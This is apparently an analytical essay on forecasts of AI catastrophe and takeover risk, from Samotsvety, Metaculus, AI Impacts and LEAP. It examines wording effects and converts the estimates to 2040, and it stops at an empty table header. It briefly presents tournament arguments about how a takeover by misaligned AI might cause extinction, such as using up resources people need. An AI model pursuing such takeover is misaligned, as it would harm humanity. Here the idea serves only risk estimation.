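In September 2022, Samotsvety, a small team of forecasters with strong records, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%. On Metaculus, where anyone can forecast, the chain of questions implied 2–2.5% at around that time.

The two figures describe different events. Samotsvety asked about AI taking control, which need not kill anyone, while the chain requires the death of 95% of humanity. Samotsvety also assumed that no other catastrophe would first stop people from building such AI, which makes its figure somewhat higher. Dropping the 95% requirement would still leave a gap, because Metaculus' skill-weighted figure for any AI catastrophe by 2100 was only about 3% in June 2022. But that figure also excludes a takeover without mass deaths, and nobody asked Metaculus forecasters how likely one was.

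Eli Lifland, who published Samotsvety's forecasts, gave Metaculus little weight because anyone can join and its users have an incentive to make shallow forecasts on many questions. Lifland guessed that fewer than 20% of those who forecast on its AI questions had done work equivalent to reading the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's long report on the subject. Lifland's own record on the site was about as good as the whole crowd's.

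However, a group of the best forecasters doesn't reliably beat the whole crowd. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* compared the two on 1,033 resolved Metaculus questions with at least 50 forecasters each, using the top 5 to 30 forecasters ranked by past performance. The top group never clearly won. On questions with more than 200 forecasters, even the crowd without its best members did better on average than the top group. This may be partly because a small group updates less often, so its forecasts go stale. Unlike Samotsvety's members, the selected users also didn't study and discuss the questions as a team. Because all of these questions had already resolved, the results are weak evidence about who is better at judging events decades away.

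In October 2024, six members of Samotsvety estimated the chance that AI would directly cause more than a million deaths in a single year within the next ten years (Samotsvety, 2024). Their estimates were 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. The published figure is 10%, which matches the geometric mean of their odds. The median of the six estimates was 13% and the mean was 17%. The team's estimates were 23% for war and 22% for a natural pandemic.

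One member's notes show how the 40% was calculated. This member put the chance of superintelligence arriving within ten years at 40%, and the chance of a million deaths at 70% if it does and 20% if it doesn't, which gives a total of 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40. The estimate counted wars fought with AI, which the rogue-AI markets exclude. Another member admitted to going back and forth between 0.2% and 20%. So a selected team can be as divided as an open crowd, and here the members disagreed partly about what to count.

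Samotsvety's estimates weren't independent of Metaculus's, either. The first comment under Samotsvety's AI forecast starts from Metaculus figures, including a 5% chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2100. Averaging the two groups' numbers therefore counts some of the same opinions twice.

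## How wording changes the answer

Samotsvety's members disagreed partly because they counted different deaths as caused by AI. Forecasters who count different things are estimating different events, so their answers should differ. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts, for example, thought an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage was far more likely than a catastrophe. People also give different answers about the same event when only the phrasing, the answer format or the surrounding questions change. These differences provide no information about AI, and published figures rarely come with a warning about them.

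### Four versions of the extinction question

Everyone in the 2023 survey got one of the three versions of the extinction question and a question about the long-run effects of HLMI. For the second question, respondents assumed that HLMI would exist at some point and divided 100% among five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The results below come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

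| Event | Respondents, 2023 | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2023 | Mean, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 15.7% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | not asked |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 20.5% |
| HLMI has extremely bad long-run effects | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% | 14% |

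Some of these differences make sense. Adding a deadline can't raise a probability, and the mean for the 100-year version is slightly lower than the mean for the version without a deadline, though the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. Taken at face value, the two means put nearly 90% of the risk within the next century. A commenter on *AI Impacts Survey*, an essay about the results, thought it logically possible but far-fetched that much of the risk lies more than 100 years away.

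The answers about control are harder to defend. Extinction caused by a failure to control advanced AI is one of the outcomes covered by the general version, which also includes other routes, such as someone using AI to build a biological weapon. The control version therefore shouldn't get a higher probability, but its mean was higher and its median was twice as high. AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so a difference in who answered is an unlikely explanation. With samples of this size, chance alone would produce a gap of 3.2 points less than 1% of the time, and the much smaller 2022 survey had a gap in the same direction.

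On a charitable reading, the phrase "future advanced AI systems" led people to assume that such systems would exist. They would then have given a conditional forecast, which can properly be higher. The results don't show whether they read it that way.

The "extremely bad" answers create a bigger problem, because the same people also answered an extinction question. Nearly anyone would call extinction extremely bad, so the chance of an extremely bad outcome should be at least as high as the chance of extinction. But the mean answer across the three versions of the extinction question was about 16.6%, compared with 9.0% for extremely bad outcomes. Many respondents must have given extinction a higher probability than extremely bad outcomes as a whole.

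The assumption that HLMI will exist doesn't make the answers consistent. Suppose a respondent estimates an 80% chance that HLMI will ever exist, a 9% chance of an extremely bad outcome if it does, and a 16.6% overall risk of extinction from AI. The risk in a world without HLMI would have to be 47%, because 0.8 × 9% + 0.2 × 47% = 16.6%. Hardly anyone believes that AI is more dangerous if it stays less capable. Another commenter on the essay suggested that some people think severe disempowerment would be good. That view would make an individual's answers consistent, but a great many researchers would have to hold it to explain a gap of over seven points.

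Whether researchers seem to be getting more or less worried can also depend on which version of the question is used. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes fell by about a third, and the share who gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. In the same survey, the mean for the general extinction question barely changed, rising by half a point.

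For December 2024, Portfolio gives a mean of 18.3% for the general version and 18.2% for all three extinction versions together, so the other two must have averaged about the same as the general one. They also did in 2023, when one was above the general version and the other below it. The combined figure therefore isn't enough to tell whether researchers still rated loss of control as likelier than extinction from AI by any route.

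AI Impacts describes the answers to the four questions as similar. This is fair if it means that many researchers take the risk seriously, since at least 38% gave a probability of 10% or more on every question. It is less helpful to someone who wants a number, because the highest mean is more than twice the lowest.

### Why a detailed event can seem likelier

Psychologists had found the same pattern in professional forecasters four decades earlier. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman describe an experiment at a 1982 forecasting congress. Some participants estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. The second group's average estimate was 0.47% and the first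 group's was 0.14%, although every case in which both events happen is also a case in which relations are suspended. The invasion gave people a reason for the break in relations, which made the break easier to imagine. Mentioning "human inability to control" AI may likewise make extinction easier to imagine.

Tversky and Derek Koehler later built a general account of such results, called support theory (*Support Theory*, 1994). Its main claim is that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description A has a level of support s(A), roughly the strength of the evidence that comes to mind, and the judged probability of A as opposed to B is

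s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

People usually judge an event more likely when its description lists its parts, because each part brings its own evidence to mind. Tversky and Koehler asked Stanford students what share of deaths in the United States came from natural causes, and the average estimate was 58%. When students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the three estimates added up to 73%.

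Under this formula, a question's wording could change someone's estimate of AI risk even if they learn nothing new about AI. Say that their support for "extinction from AI" is 1 and for "no extinction from AI" is 19, which gives a judged probability of 1/20, or 5%. If a questionnaire splits extinction into accidents, misuse and loss of control, with supports of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, the total support for extinction rises to 1.8 and its judged probability to 1.8/20.8, or 8.7%. If the questionnaire instead lists several ways in which things could go well, and their supports add up to 30, the probability of extinction falls to 1/31, or 3.2%.

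This could explain the low figure for extremely bad outcomes. Respondents answered the extinction question with one number, and the only alternative was that extinction wouldn't happen. The other question listed four alternatives to the extremely bad outcome, two of them good and one neutral, and respondents had to divide 100% among all five. Support theory predicts a lower number for the worst outcome in the second format, which is what the survey found. But the two questions also differ in other ways, and AI Impacts didn't design them to test the theory.

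Support theory also suggests some caution about two results from earlier sections. The MIT Delphi study had experts judge 24 separate risks, so each risk got more attention than it would have in a single question about AI catastrophe. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, the prompt gave the AI models the Expert Survey's general question word for word, but it also described four possible causes with examples, including engineered pathogens, autonomous weapons and AI systems that seek power. The researchers who took the survey had seen no such list in the question itself. Their median in 2023 was 5%, half that of the models. The list may have had nothing to do with the difference, but the study can't rule out an effect because it used only one prompt. The close agreement among the 241 models doesn't rule it out either, since the same wording could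 have pushed them all in the same direction.

A list can also make people overlook what it leaves out. In a 1978 experiment by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, participants saw a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start and estimated how often each was to blame. With the full diagram, they put 8% of failures under "all other problems". When the experimenters removed several common causes from the diagram, that share should have risen to 47%, but it rose only to 14%. Someone who estimates AI risk by going through a list of known dangers could similarly underestimate the total by giving too little weight to dangers nobody has thought of.

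### The same risk as a percentage and as odds

Estimates from the Expert Survey's versions differ by at most about a factor of two, but the largest known effect of wording on extinction estimates is a factor of 750,000. It comes from a test on college graduates that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023. When the institute asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%, or 1 in 20. When it asked for odds in the form "1 in X" and gave examples of unlikely events, such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million.

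Those medians are for extinction from any cause. Grace and colleagues report that the graduates' answers about existential risk from AI also differed by nearly six orders of magnitude.

The two questions differed in both the answer format and the examples, so their results don't show which mattered more. Either could plausibly affect the answers. Someone who thinks in whole percentages and considers extinction very unlikely but possible will probably say 1% or a little more, because there is no whole percentage between 0% and 1%. With "1 in X", the same person can write "1 in a million" as easily as "1 in 100". The examples suggest what sort of number suits a very unlikely event.

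Neither median seems to reflect a settled belief. The tournament's superforecasters, who had months to think, put extinction from AI alone by 2100 at 0.38%, or about 1 in 263. The graduates' 1 in 15 million is about 57,000 times lower, even though it covers every cause, including nuclear war and pandemics. Their other median, 5%, is higher than the tournament's AI experts gave for extinction from AI. This suggests that most members of the public don't have a probability of extinction in mind before someone asks for one, and that polls of the public are weak evidence about the size of the risk.

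It is much less clear that experts are this easily swayed. Grace and colleagues accept that examples of rare events might lower their respondents' figures too, but they expect expertise and numerical training to limit the effect. They also note that researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher numbers, and take this to suggest that further examples of risks wouldn't lower the numbers radically. This argument is weak, because people who have thought a lot about AI risk haven't necessarily compared it with other risks such as lightning. Giving half of a future sample of researchers the "1 in X" version would be an easy way to settle the question.

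Wording cannot explain every large gap, however. The two sides of the adversarial collaboration answered the same strictly defined question, and their final estimates still differed widely.

### Anchors and round numbers

The lightning example probably worked as an anchor, a number that pulls later estimates towards itself. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes the classic demonstration. Each participant watched the spin of a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. Participants first judged whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65, although the number was obviously irrelevant to the question.

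An answer scale can have a similar effect, because people take it as a hint about what is normal. In 1985, Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked Germans how much television they watched each day. When most of the options were below two and a half hours, 16% reported watching more than that, compared with 38% when most of the options were above it.

The Expert Survey lets respondents enter any number, which avoids hints of this kind but does not stop them from favoring round numbers. A researcher who thinks the risk is around 3% may well write 1% or 5%, which differ by a factor of five.

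In *Fifty-Fifty = 50%?* (1999), Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argue that many people who answer 50% mean "I don't know", not that the event has an even chance of happening. This may have affected the results at the Harvard event, where the median answer on extinction or disempowerment was in the 40–60% band. Someone with no idea could have picked that band because it was in the middle.

The Harvard question also differed from the original in content, because the organisers added a parenthesis with the word "unimpeded", which invites people to imagine AI development without interference from governments or anyone else. Estimates made on that assumption should be higher than overall estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists the added word and the answer bands among the likely reasons for the gap between the audience and the researchers. No second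 group at the event answered the question in its original wording, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed.

### All tasks or all occupations

In the Expert Survey, AI Impacts asked some respondents when HLMI would be feasible and others when "full automation of labor" would be. The two definitions are nearly the same, except that HLMI's refers to every task and full automation's refers to every occupation. Both groups were supposed to consider only what is feasible, ignoring whether anyone would use the machines.

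The researchers gave much later dates when asked about occupations than when asked about tasks. In December 2024 they gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task, by 2042, and an even chance of full automation, meaning machines that can do every occupation, by 2098. Since occupations consist of tasks, full automation should arrive no later than HLMI. The gap of 56 years was down from 69 in 2023 and over a century in 2022. TheZvi's *AI Impacts Survey* discusses the finding under the heading "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions".

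Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Respondents may also have ignored the instruction about feasibility when they thought about whole jobs, and pictured hospitals actually replacing their surgeons. Or they may have thought of physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks.

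The order of the questions could matter as well. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents estimated when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, most often one in computing or mathematics, the category closest to their own work. By the time they reached the main question, they had already thought of a hard case and a distant date, which could have anchored their answer. Respondents asked about HLMI did not answer these questions first.

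Sarma and colleagues cite this gap as evidence that framing strongly affects expert surveys, but they describe HLMI as the ability to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. That is much easier than doing every task, which is what the AI Impacts definition requires. Under the easier definition, a long wait between HLMI and full automation would be reasonable. The gap is puzzling only under the AI Impacts definition, so a reader who relies on Sarma and colleagues' summary could mistake an unexplained inconsistency for a sensible distinction.

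One approach is to treat the HLMI question, which asks about tasks, and the question about occupations as measurements of the same thing. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* does this and estimates a 20% chance that all tasks or occupations can be automated by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103. In the 2023 survey, the HLMI question alone gave a 50% chance by 2047. Other choices in the reanalysis may explain some of the drop, but including the answers about occupations was bound to make the dates later.

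### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts also varied how it asked about timing. Half the respondents gave the years by which they thought a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The other half gave the probability that it would happen within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Someone with firm beliefs would give answers that fit the same probability curve either way.

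In the 2023 survey, respondents who were asked to name years put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away, in 2040, while those asked to name probabilities put it 34 years away, in 2057. Earlier rounds differed in the same direction. AI Impacts doesn't know which method is more accurate, so it weights them equally, and its published date of 2047 is a compromise between two groups who seem to disagree by 17 years. Even the longer forecast of 34 years was shorter than the 2022 combined forecast of 37 years, so the move towards shorter timelines between the two surveys was real.

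Anchoring may also play a part. Half the sample was asked about fixed periods, including 50 years, which suggests that half a century is a normal wait, while the other half saw no dates. People may also avoid extreme probabilities. A researcher who would name 2040 as the year by which the chance reaches 50% might hesitate to write 90% for 50 years from now, which would shift the fitted curve later.

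Most AI risk figures are probabilities for a fixed date. If the same wording effect applies to them, asking people when the chance of a catastrophe will reach 5% would produce an earlier date than their probabilities for 2050 and 2100 imply. No study of AI catastrophe seems to have tried both methods on the same question.

### A vote share reported as a probability

Wording can also mislead when a report describes a different question from the one people answered. In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute wrote in *Introducing LEAP* that the average expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel "thinks there is a 23% chance" of rapid AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. The survey had described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios and asked what percentage of the panel would choose each one, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened, not how likely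 each one was.

The institute asked the question this way because no statistic will show whether progress was "moderate" or "rapid". It can instead use a later vote of the panel to score forecasts and pay prizes.

Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum, among them the writer titotal, objected that an expected share of votes is not a probability. A candidate with 55% of the expected vote may have a 90% chance of winning the election. On the panel's question, two forecasters can give the same answer and hold very different beliefs:

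- One sees a 10% chance that progress by 2030 is so plainly rapid that 95% of the panel says so, and a 90% chance of a less dramatic outcome that 15% of the panel still calls rapid. The expected share is 0.10 × 95% + 0.90 × 15% = 23%.
- Another sees a 30% chance of an outcome that 70% of the panel calls rapid, and a 70% chance of one that only 3% calls rapid. The expected share is 0.30 × 70% + 0.70 × 3%, which is also about 23%.

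Two forecasters can expect the same share of the panel to choose "rapid" even if one thinks a majority for "rapid" is three times as likely as the other does. An expected share equals a probability only if the panel is certain to be unanimous. The question was also unclear about whether forecasters should give the average share or the most likely one. One critic imagined a forecaster who was 51% sure of an unmistakable technological revolution by 2030 and 49% sure of no progress at all. That forecaster could reasonably answer 51%, the average share, or 100%, the most likely one.

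The same critic also objected that even the slow scenario required AI that could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and that could plan and book a family holiday. The critic added that there was no option for less progress, and that calling this one "slow" might have influenced what people regarded as normal. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" covers anything slower or faster than the descriptions, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. This answers the point about missing options, but it also shows that respondents understood the scenarios very differently, which makes a future vote on them harder to interpret.

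The author defended using a later vote to settle the question but agreed to add the words "best matching". By early December 2025 the institute had gone further, correcting both the report and the announcement to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario as the closest match.

The correction matters a great deal when quoting the panel on the chance of rapid progress, but less when estimating the overall chance of catastrophe. With the panel's medians for a catastrophe by 2050, and an assumed 3% for moderate progress, the uncorrected shares give 0.23 × 5% + 0.49 × 3% + 0.28 × 1% = 2.9%. If the real chance of rapid progress is only 10% and the other 13 percentage points go to the moderate scenario, the total is 2.6%.

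## Bringing estimates to the same event and the same year

Those totals are for 2050, because the Forecasting Research Institute asked about catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100, but not 2040. Most other studies also left out 2040 or set no deadline. An estimate for 2040 therefore depends on assumptions about when a catastrophe would happen, and often also about how fast AI progresses and how many people die. Different assumptions can make the estimate several times larger or smaller.

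### Spreading the risk evenly

Let F(t) be the chance that an event happens by the end of year t, so that 1 − F(t) is the chance of getting that far without it. The hazard rate, h, is the chance that the event happens in a given year if it hasn't happened before. If h stays the same from 2030 to 2050, the world has the same chance of getting safely through each of the two decades, (1 − h)¹⁰. This gives two equations:

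1 − F(2040) = (1 − F(2030)) × (1 − h)¹⁰

1 − F(2050) = (1 − F(2040)) × (1 − h)¹⁰

Dividing one by the other removes h and leaves

1 − F(2040) = √[(1 − F(2030)) × (1 − F(2050))].

In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' medians for a catastrophe were 0.35% by 2030 and 5% by 2050. The chances of no catastrophe by those dates are therefore 0.9965 and 0.95. The square root of their product is 0.973, so the estimate for 2040 is 2.7%. The superforecasters' medians of 0.01% and 0.73% give 0.37%. For LEAP's experts in 2026, the same calculation gives 0.5% if AI progress is slow and 3.0% if it is rapid. With risks this small, the formula gives almost exactly the average of the two medians.

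The medians also show whether a constant hazard is plausible. This table converts them into an average annual risk for each period, counting from the end of each survey and taking "by 2030" to mean by the end of 2030.

| Average yearly risk of an AI catastrophe | Until 2030 | 2030–2050 | 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.036% | 0.028% |
| Tournament AI experts | 0.04% | 0.24% | 0.15% |
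| LEAP experts, slow progress | 0.02% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | 0.22% | 0.21% | 0.11% |

The yearly risk is close to constant up to 2050 only in the last row, so the 3.0% is the most reliable of the four conversions. The superforecasters' yearly risk is about 30 times higher after 2030 than before, and it presumably rises over several years rather than jumping at the start of 2031. If it rose linearly from almost zero in 2030, a quarter of the risk for 2030–2050 would fall before 2040. The figures for 2040 would then be 0.19% for the superforecasters and 1.5% for the AI experts. If three-quarters of the risk fell before 2040, because the world learned to handle the technology after a dangerous decade, the figures would be 0.55% and 3.9%.

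Estimates for 2100 can be converted to 2040 with only a modest loss of accuracy. Assuming a constant hazard from the date of the survey, the 2100 medians alone give 2040 figures of 0.5% for the superforecasters, 2.9% for the AI experts and 2.0% for LEAP's rapid scenario. All three are within a factor of 1.5 of the figures derived from nearer dates.

### Medians are not one person's forecast

The formula treats two medians as if one person held both, but the forecaster in the middle for 2030 may be a different person from the one in the middle for 2050. Take three forecasters who each believe in a constant hazard between the two dates:

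| | By 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 0% | 5.1% | 10% |
| Forecaster B | 1% | 1.5% | 2% |
| Forecaster C | 3% | 3.5% | 4% |
| Median | 1% | 3.5% | 4% |

Applying the formula to the medians for 2030 and 2050 gives 2.5% for 2040, but the true median is 3.5%. The 2030 median (1%) is B's estimate and the 2050 median (4%) is C's, and nobody in the group expects the risk to rise from 1% to 4%.

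Converting each person's answers before taking the median avoids this problem, but it requires the individual responses. Without them, the 2040 median can still be bounded. If the same people answered for each year and nobody gave a lower probability for a later deadline, it must lie between the medians for 2030 and 2050. For the tournament's AI experts, that range is 0.35% to 5%, which is wide but requires no assumption about how quickly the probability rises between those years.

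### When a deadline falls before 2040

Extending an estimate past the last date a forecaster gave is much less reliable than estimating between two dates they gave. Hubinger's "more than 10%" covers the ten years to about September 2036, so it is a minimum for 2040. If the hazard rate stayed constant, a 10% risk over those ten years would grow to 14% by the end of 2040.

Assuming a constant hazard can misrepresent a forecaster's view. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk of extinction at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. A constant hazard would turn this into 99.7% by the end of 2040. Williams may not believe this, since someone who expects a short, very dangerous transition could also expect the survivors to be fairly safe afterwards.

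The MIT Delphi study has the same problem, because its experts rated harm only up to 2030. At a constant hazard, the 21.5% that Saeri and colleagues report for dangerous capabilities over five years would become 52% over fifteen. But participants judged only those five years, and didn't say whether the next ten would be equally risky. We can safely conclude only that a consistent figure for 2040 can't be below 21.5%.

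### Tying the risk to the arrival of HLMI

The 100-year version of the Expert Survey's extinction question had a median answer of 5% in October 2023. If the hazard is constant, the risk over the 17 years to 2040 is 1 − 0.95^0.17, or about 0.9%.

This spreads the risk evenly over a century in which the respondents expected AI to change radically. Someone who thinks the risk comes mainly from very capable AI should expect little of it before such AI exists and more afterward. The same survey includes estimates of when that might be. Grace and colleagues found that the combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

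Let G(t) be the chance that HLMI exists by year t, and c the chance that it causes extinction or disempowerment once it does. If there is no danger before HLMI, and any disaster follows immediately, then

F(2040) = c × G(2040) and F(2123) = c × G(2123) = 5%.

G(2040) is 36% if we interpolate linearly between the survey's two dates, and 39% if we assume a constant hazard between them. If HLMI is certain to arrive by 2123, c is 5% and the risk by 2040 is 1.8–1.9%, about twice the earlier result. If HLMI has only an 80% chance of arriving by 2123, c must be higher to produce the same 5%, and the risk by 2040 rises to about 2.3%.

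The assumption that disaster immediately follows HLMI greatly affects the estimate. If disaster came ten years after HLMI, only machines that arrived by 2030 could cause it by 2040. On the survey's curve, HLMI has about a 16% chance of arriving by 2030, so the risk by 2040 would be 0.8%, slightly less than the constant-hazard figure. The researchers expected some delay before AI far surpassed human level. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession was 10% for two years after HLMI and 60% for thirty years after.

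The tournament's follow-up survey also suggests a delay between AGI and any extinction, at least in the superforecasters' view. According to Hadshar, their median probability of extinction, assuming AGI by 2070, was 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, so about two-thirds of the risk came at least 30 years after AGI. The AI experts' median rose only from 6% to 7%. Some of the later risk may be unrelated to AI, but the superforecasters clearly didn't picture a disaster in the first few months after AGI.

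The calculation could also err in the opposite direction, because it uses the same c whenever HLMI arrives, although early arrival would leave less time to prepare. If c were 10% for HLMI that arrives by 2040 and 2.2% for HLMI that arrives later, the total would still be 5%, but 3.6 percentage points of it would fall before 2040.

The estimate also depends on the choice of milestone. The same survey's combined forecast for full automation of labor was 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116. Using that curve instead of the one for HLMI, and extending it slightly to 2123, gives a risk of 1.1% by 2040. Respondents who named years for HLMI gave it a 50% chance by 2040, which would give a risk of 2.5%. These estimates all start from the same median of 5%, and the survey doesn't show which milestone respondents associated with the danger.

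### Figures with no deadline

The researchers' best-known figure, the 10% median from December 2024, has no deadline. A constant yearly risk can't represent it, because even a small one adds up to near certainty over enough time. A forecaster who gives 10% for all time must believe that the danger eventually passes or that it depends on a one-time event.

The arrival of HLMI is an obvious candidate. In the December 2024 round, HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2042, so its chance of arriving by 2040 was slightly lower. If HLMI is certain to arrive eventually and any disaster follows immediately, the 10% risk becomes just under 5% by 2040.

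LEAP's forecasts from April and May 2026 lead to a lower figure. The Forecasting Research Institute reports an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if AGI comes, a median date of 2050 and a 25% chance that it comes by 2039. Together these give a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050, which interpolates to about 22% by 2040. If the researchers' 10% is still taken to be their estimate given that AGI eventually comes, multiplying it by 22% gives 2.2%.

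LEAP's experts gave later dates for what looks like an easier milestone, since LEAP's definition of AGI requires no physical skills and allows it to cost up to five times as much as human labour. But a majority of the panel has to agree that AGI exists, which could add some years. The gap in dates comes mostly from differences between the two groups or between the two questions, and choosing one set of dates over the other changes the converted risk by more than a factor of two.

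### The smaller harm event

Estimating a 2040 figure takes less guesswork for LEAP's smaller harm event. The experts gave the event a 62% chance of happening by the end of 2050, with half of that probability falling by 2035, so their figure for 2040 lies between 31% and 62%. The superforecasters gave it a 70% chance, split the same way, so their figure lies between 35% and 70%.

Assuming a constant yearly hazard between 2035 and 2050 gives a 2040 estimate of 43% for the experts and 50% for the superforecasters. This assumption fits the experts' answers fairly well. Their answers imply a 16% chance by 2031, which means a yearly hazard of 3–4% until then, followed by about 5% until 2035 and 4% from 2035 to 2050.

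The timing question is slightly ambiguous, however. The Forecasting Research Institute describes it as conditional on the event occurring, and some respondents may have considered an event at any time instead of one by 2050. The probability they would give to the event ever happening would be higher than 62%, and half of that would be more than 31%. The true figure for 2035 could therefore be somewhat higher, which would also raise the minimum for 2040.

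### Removing a condition

Weighting LEAP's scenarios by their chances, a step known as the law of total probability, also works for 2040. If m is the risk by 2040 in the moderate scenario, the overall estimate is

P(slow) × 0.5% + P(moderate) × m + P(rapid) × 3.0%.

One set of weights comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a separate survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. On average, its 69 economists gave a 47% chance that moderate progress would best match the world in 2030, 14% that rapid progress would, and 39% that slow progress would. The missing risk under moderate progress, m, presumably lies between the risks under slow and rapid progress, which puts the overall risk of catastrophe by 2040 between 0.9% and 2.1%. The survey's AI experts gave moderate and rapid progress a combined 62%, and its superforecasters gave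 them 55%, so the upper bound would be 2.1% with the experts' weights and 1.9% with the superforecasters'.

There are several reasons not to trust these weights too far:

- The economists who supplied them are mostly not the people who gave the catastrophe forecasts. An expert who thinks rapid progress likely may also think it especially dangerous, and multiplying two group averages misses that connection.
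- The instructions told respondents to allow for disagreement among the experts who would later judge which scenario had come true. The weights may therefore partly describe a future vote, the same difficulty that affected LEAP's own scenario question.
- Respondents also saw LEAP's earlier averages for the three scenarios before answering, which could have anchored them.
- The survey closed in February 2026, and the AI results of the following months may have changed many minds about rapid progress.

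If moderate progress is no safer than slow progress and no more dangerous than rapid progress, the overall risk lies between 0.5% and 3.0%, whatever the weights. This range is more useful than a single figure such as 1.5%, which would look precise but depend almost entirely on m and the weights. Readers with firm views can narrow the range. For example, giving rapid progress at least a 50% chance raises the minimum to about 1.8%.

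Borrowing weights from another source works even less well for a single person's forecast. Williams's 70% is conditional on no regulation or slowdown until about September 2029. LEAP's median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, and 50% by 2030, that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. If that counted as regulation, the chance of no regulation would be 50–75%, and the unconditional risk would be at least 35–53%. But this combines one worried researcher's estimate of the danger with a panel's political forecast, and perhaps nobody holds both views. A single restricted release might also do nothing to reduce the risk Williams has in mind.

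Combining the MIT study's two scenarios into an overall estimate also requires the probability that governments and companies will take practical measures. Even with those measures in place, the experts put five of the 24 risks above 10%, including environmental harm and inequality and unemployment.

### From catastrophe to extinction

LEAP's summary gives no extinction forecast, so a reader who wants one has to multiply its catastrophe figure by the chance that a catastrophe ends in extinction. The tournament's medians give a rough estimate of that chance.

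| Extinction median divided by catastrophe median | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | 1% | 4% | 18% |
| Tournament AI experts | 6% | 22% | 25% |

The ratio of extinction risk to catastrophe risk depends on who is asked and rises with the deadline, especially among the superforecasters. This may be because they expected early disasters to come from accidents or misuse of fairly limited systems, and thought that only much later AI would be capable of killing everyone. If the hazard rate is constant, extinction risk by 2040 is 0.015% for the superforecasters and 0.6% for the AI experts, or about 4% and 21% of their catastrophe risks.

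Applying those ratios to LEAP's 3.0% for rapid progress gives extinction risks of 0.12% and 0.6%. Metaculus forecasts of the chance that an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95% of people have ranged from 22% to 57%, which would give 0.7% to 1.7%, although these figures include disasters that leave hundreds of millions alive. The highest of these results is about 14 times the lowest, even though all of them use the same 3.0%.

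The ratios of extinction risk to catastrophe risk for other dangers don't help convert estimates for AI. The superforecasters' estimate of the risk of extinction from nuclear weapons by 2100 was only about 2% of their estimate for a nuclear catastrophe, and for pandemics the ratio was below 1%. They evidently thought the chance that a catastrophe would lead to extinction was different for AI.

The teams in the tournament disagreed about how likely an AI catastrophe would be to end in extinction. Some forecasters argued that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort of hunting them down. Others replied that an AI could cause extinction without hunting anyone, by using up resources that people need or cooling the planet to suit its machines, and that it might only have to succeed once. If the typical AI catastrophe is an engineered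 virus released by a terrorist, a low ratio of extinction risk to catastrophe risk makes sense. If it is a takeover by a system that has no use for people, the ratio could be close to one. More precise definitions won't settle this disagreement, because it is about what AI would do.

Another problem is that dividing one median by another doesn't give the typical person's ratio, for the same reason that medians for two years don't form one person's curve. To estimate AI's share of all catastrophe risk, the Forecasting Research Institute calculated each respondent's ratio and then took the median. The same method would work here.

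Because disempowerment need not kill anyone, no ratio between death tolls can turn the Expert Survey's 5% or 10% into a risk of catastrophe.

### Estimates for 2040

Figures in the table below can be soundly compared if they share a death threshold, a conversion method and a survey. This is true of the tournament's two groups, whose catastrophe figures for 2040 differ by a factor of seven. It is also true of LEAP's slow and rapid figures, and the difference between them shows how much those experts' estimates depend on the speed of progress. Comparing the tournament's AI experts with LEAP's is only a rough guide, because the two groups had different members and LEAP's forecasts were conditional. The ranges in brackets are the limits that hold without assuming a constant hazard.

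| Event by 2040 | Who answered, and when | Estimate | Assumption | Sound comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
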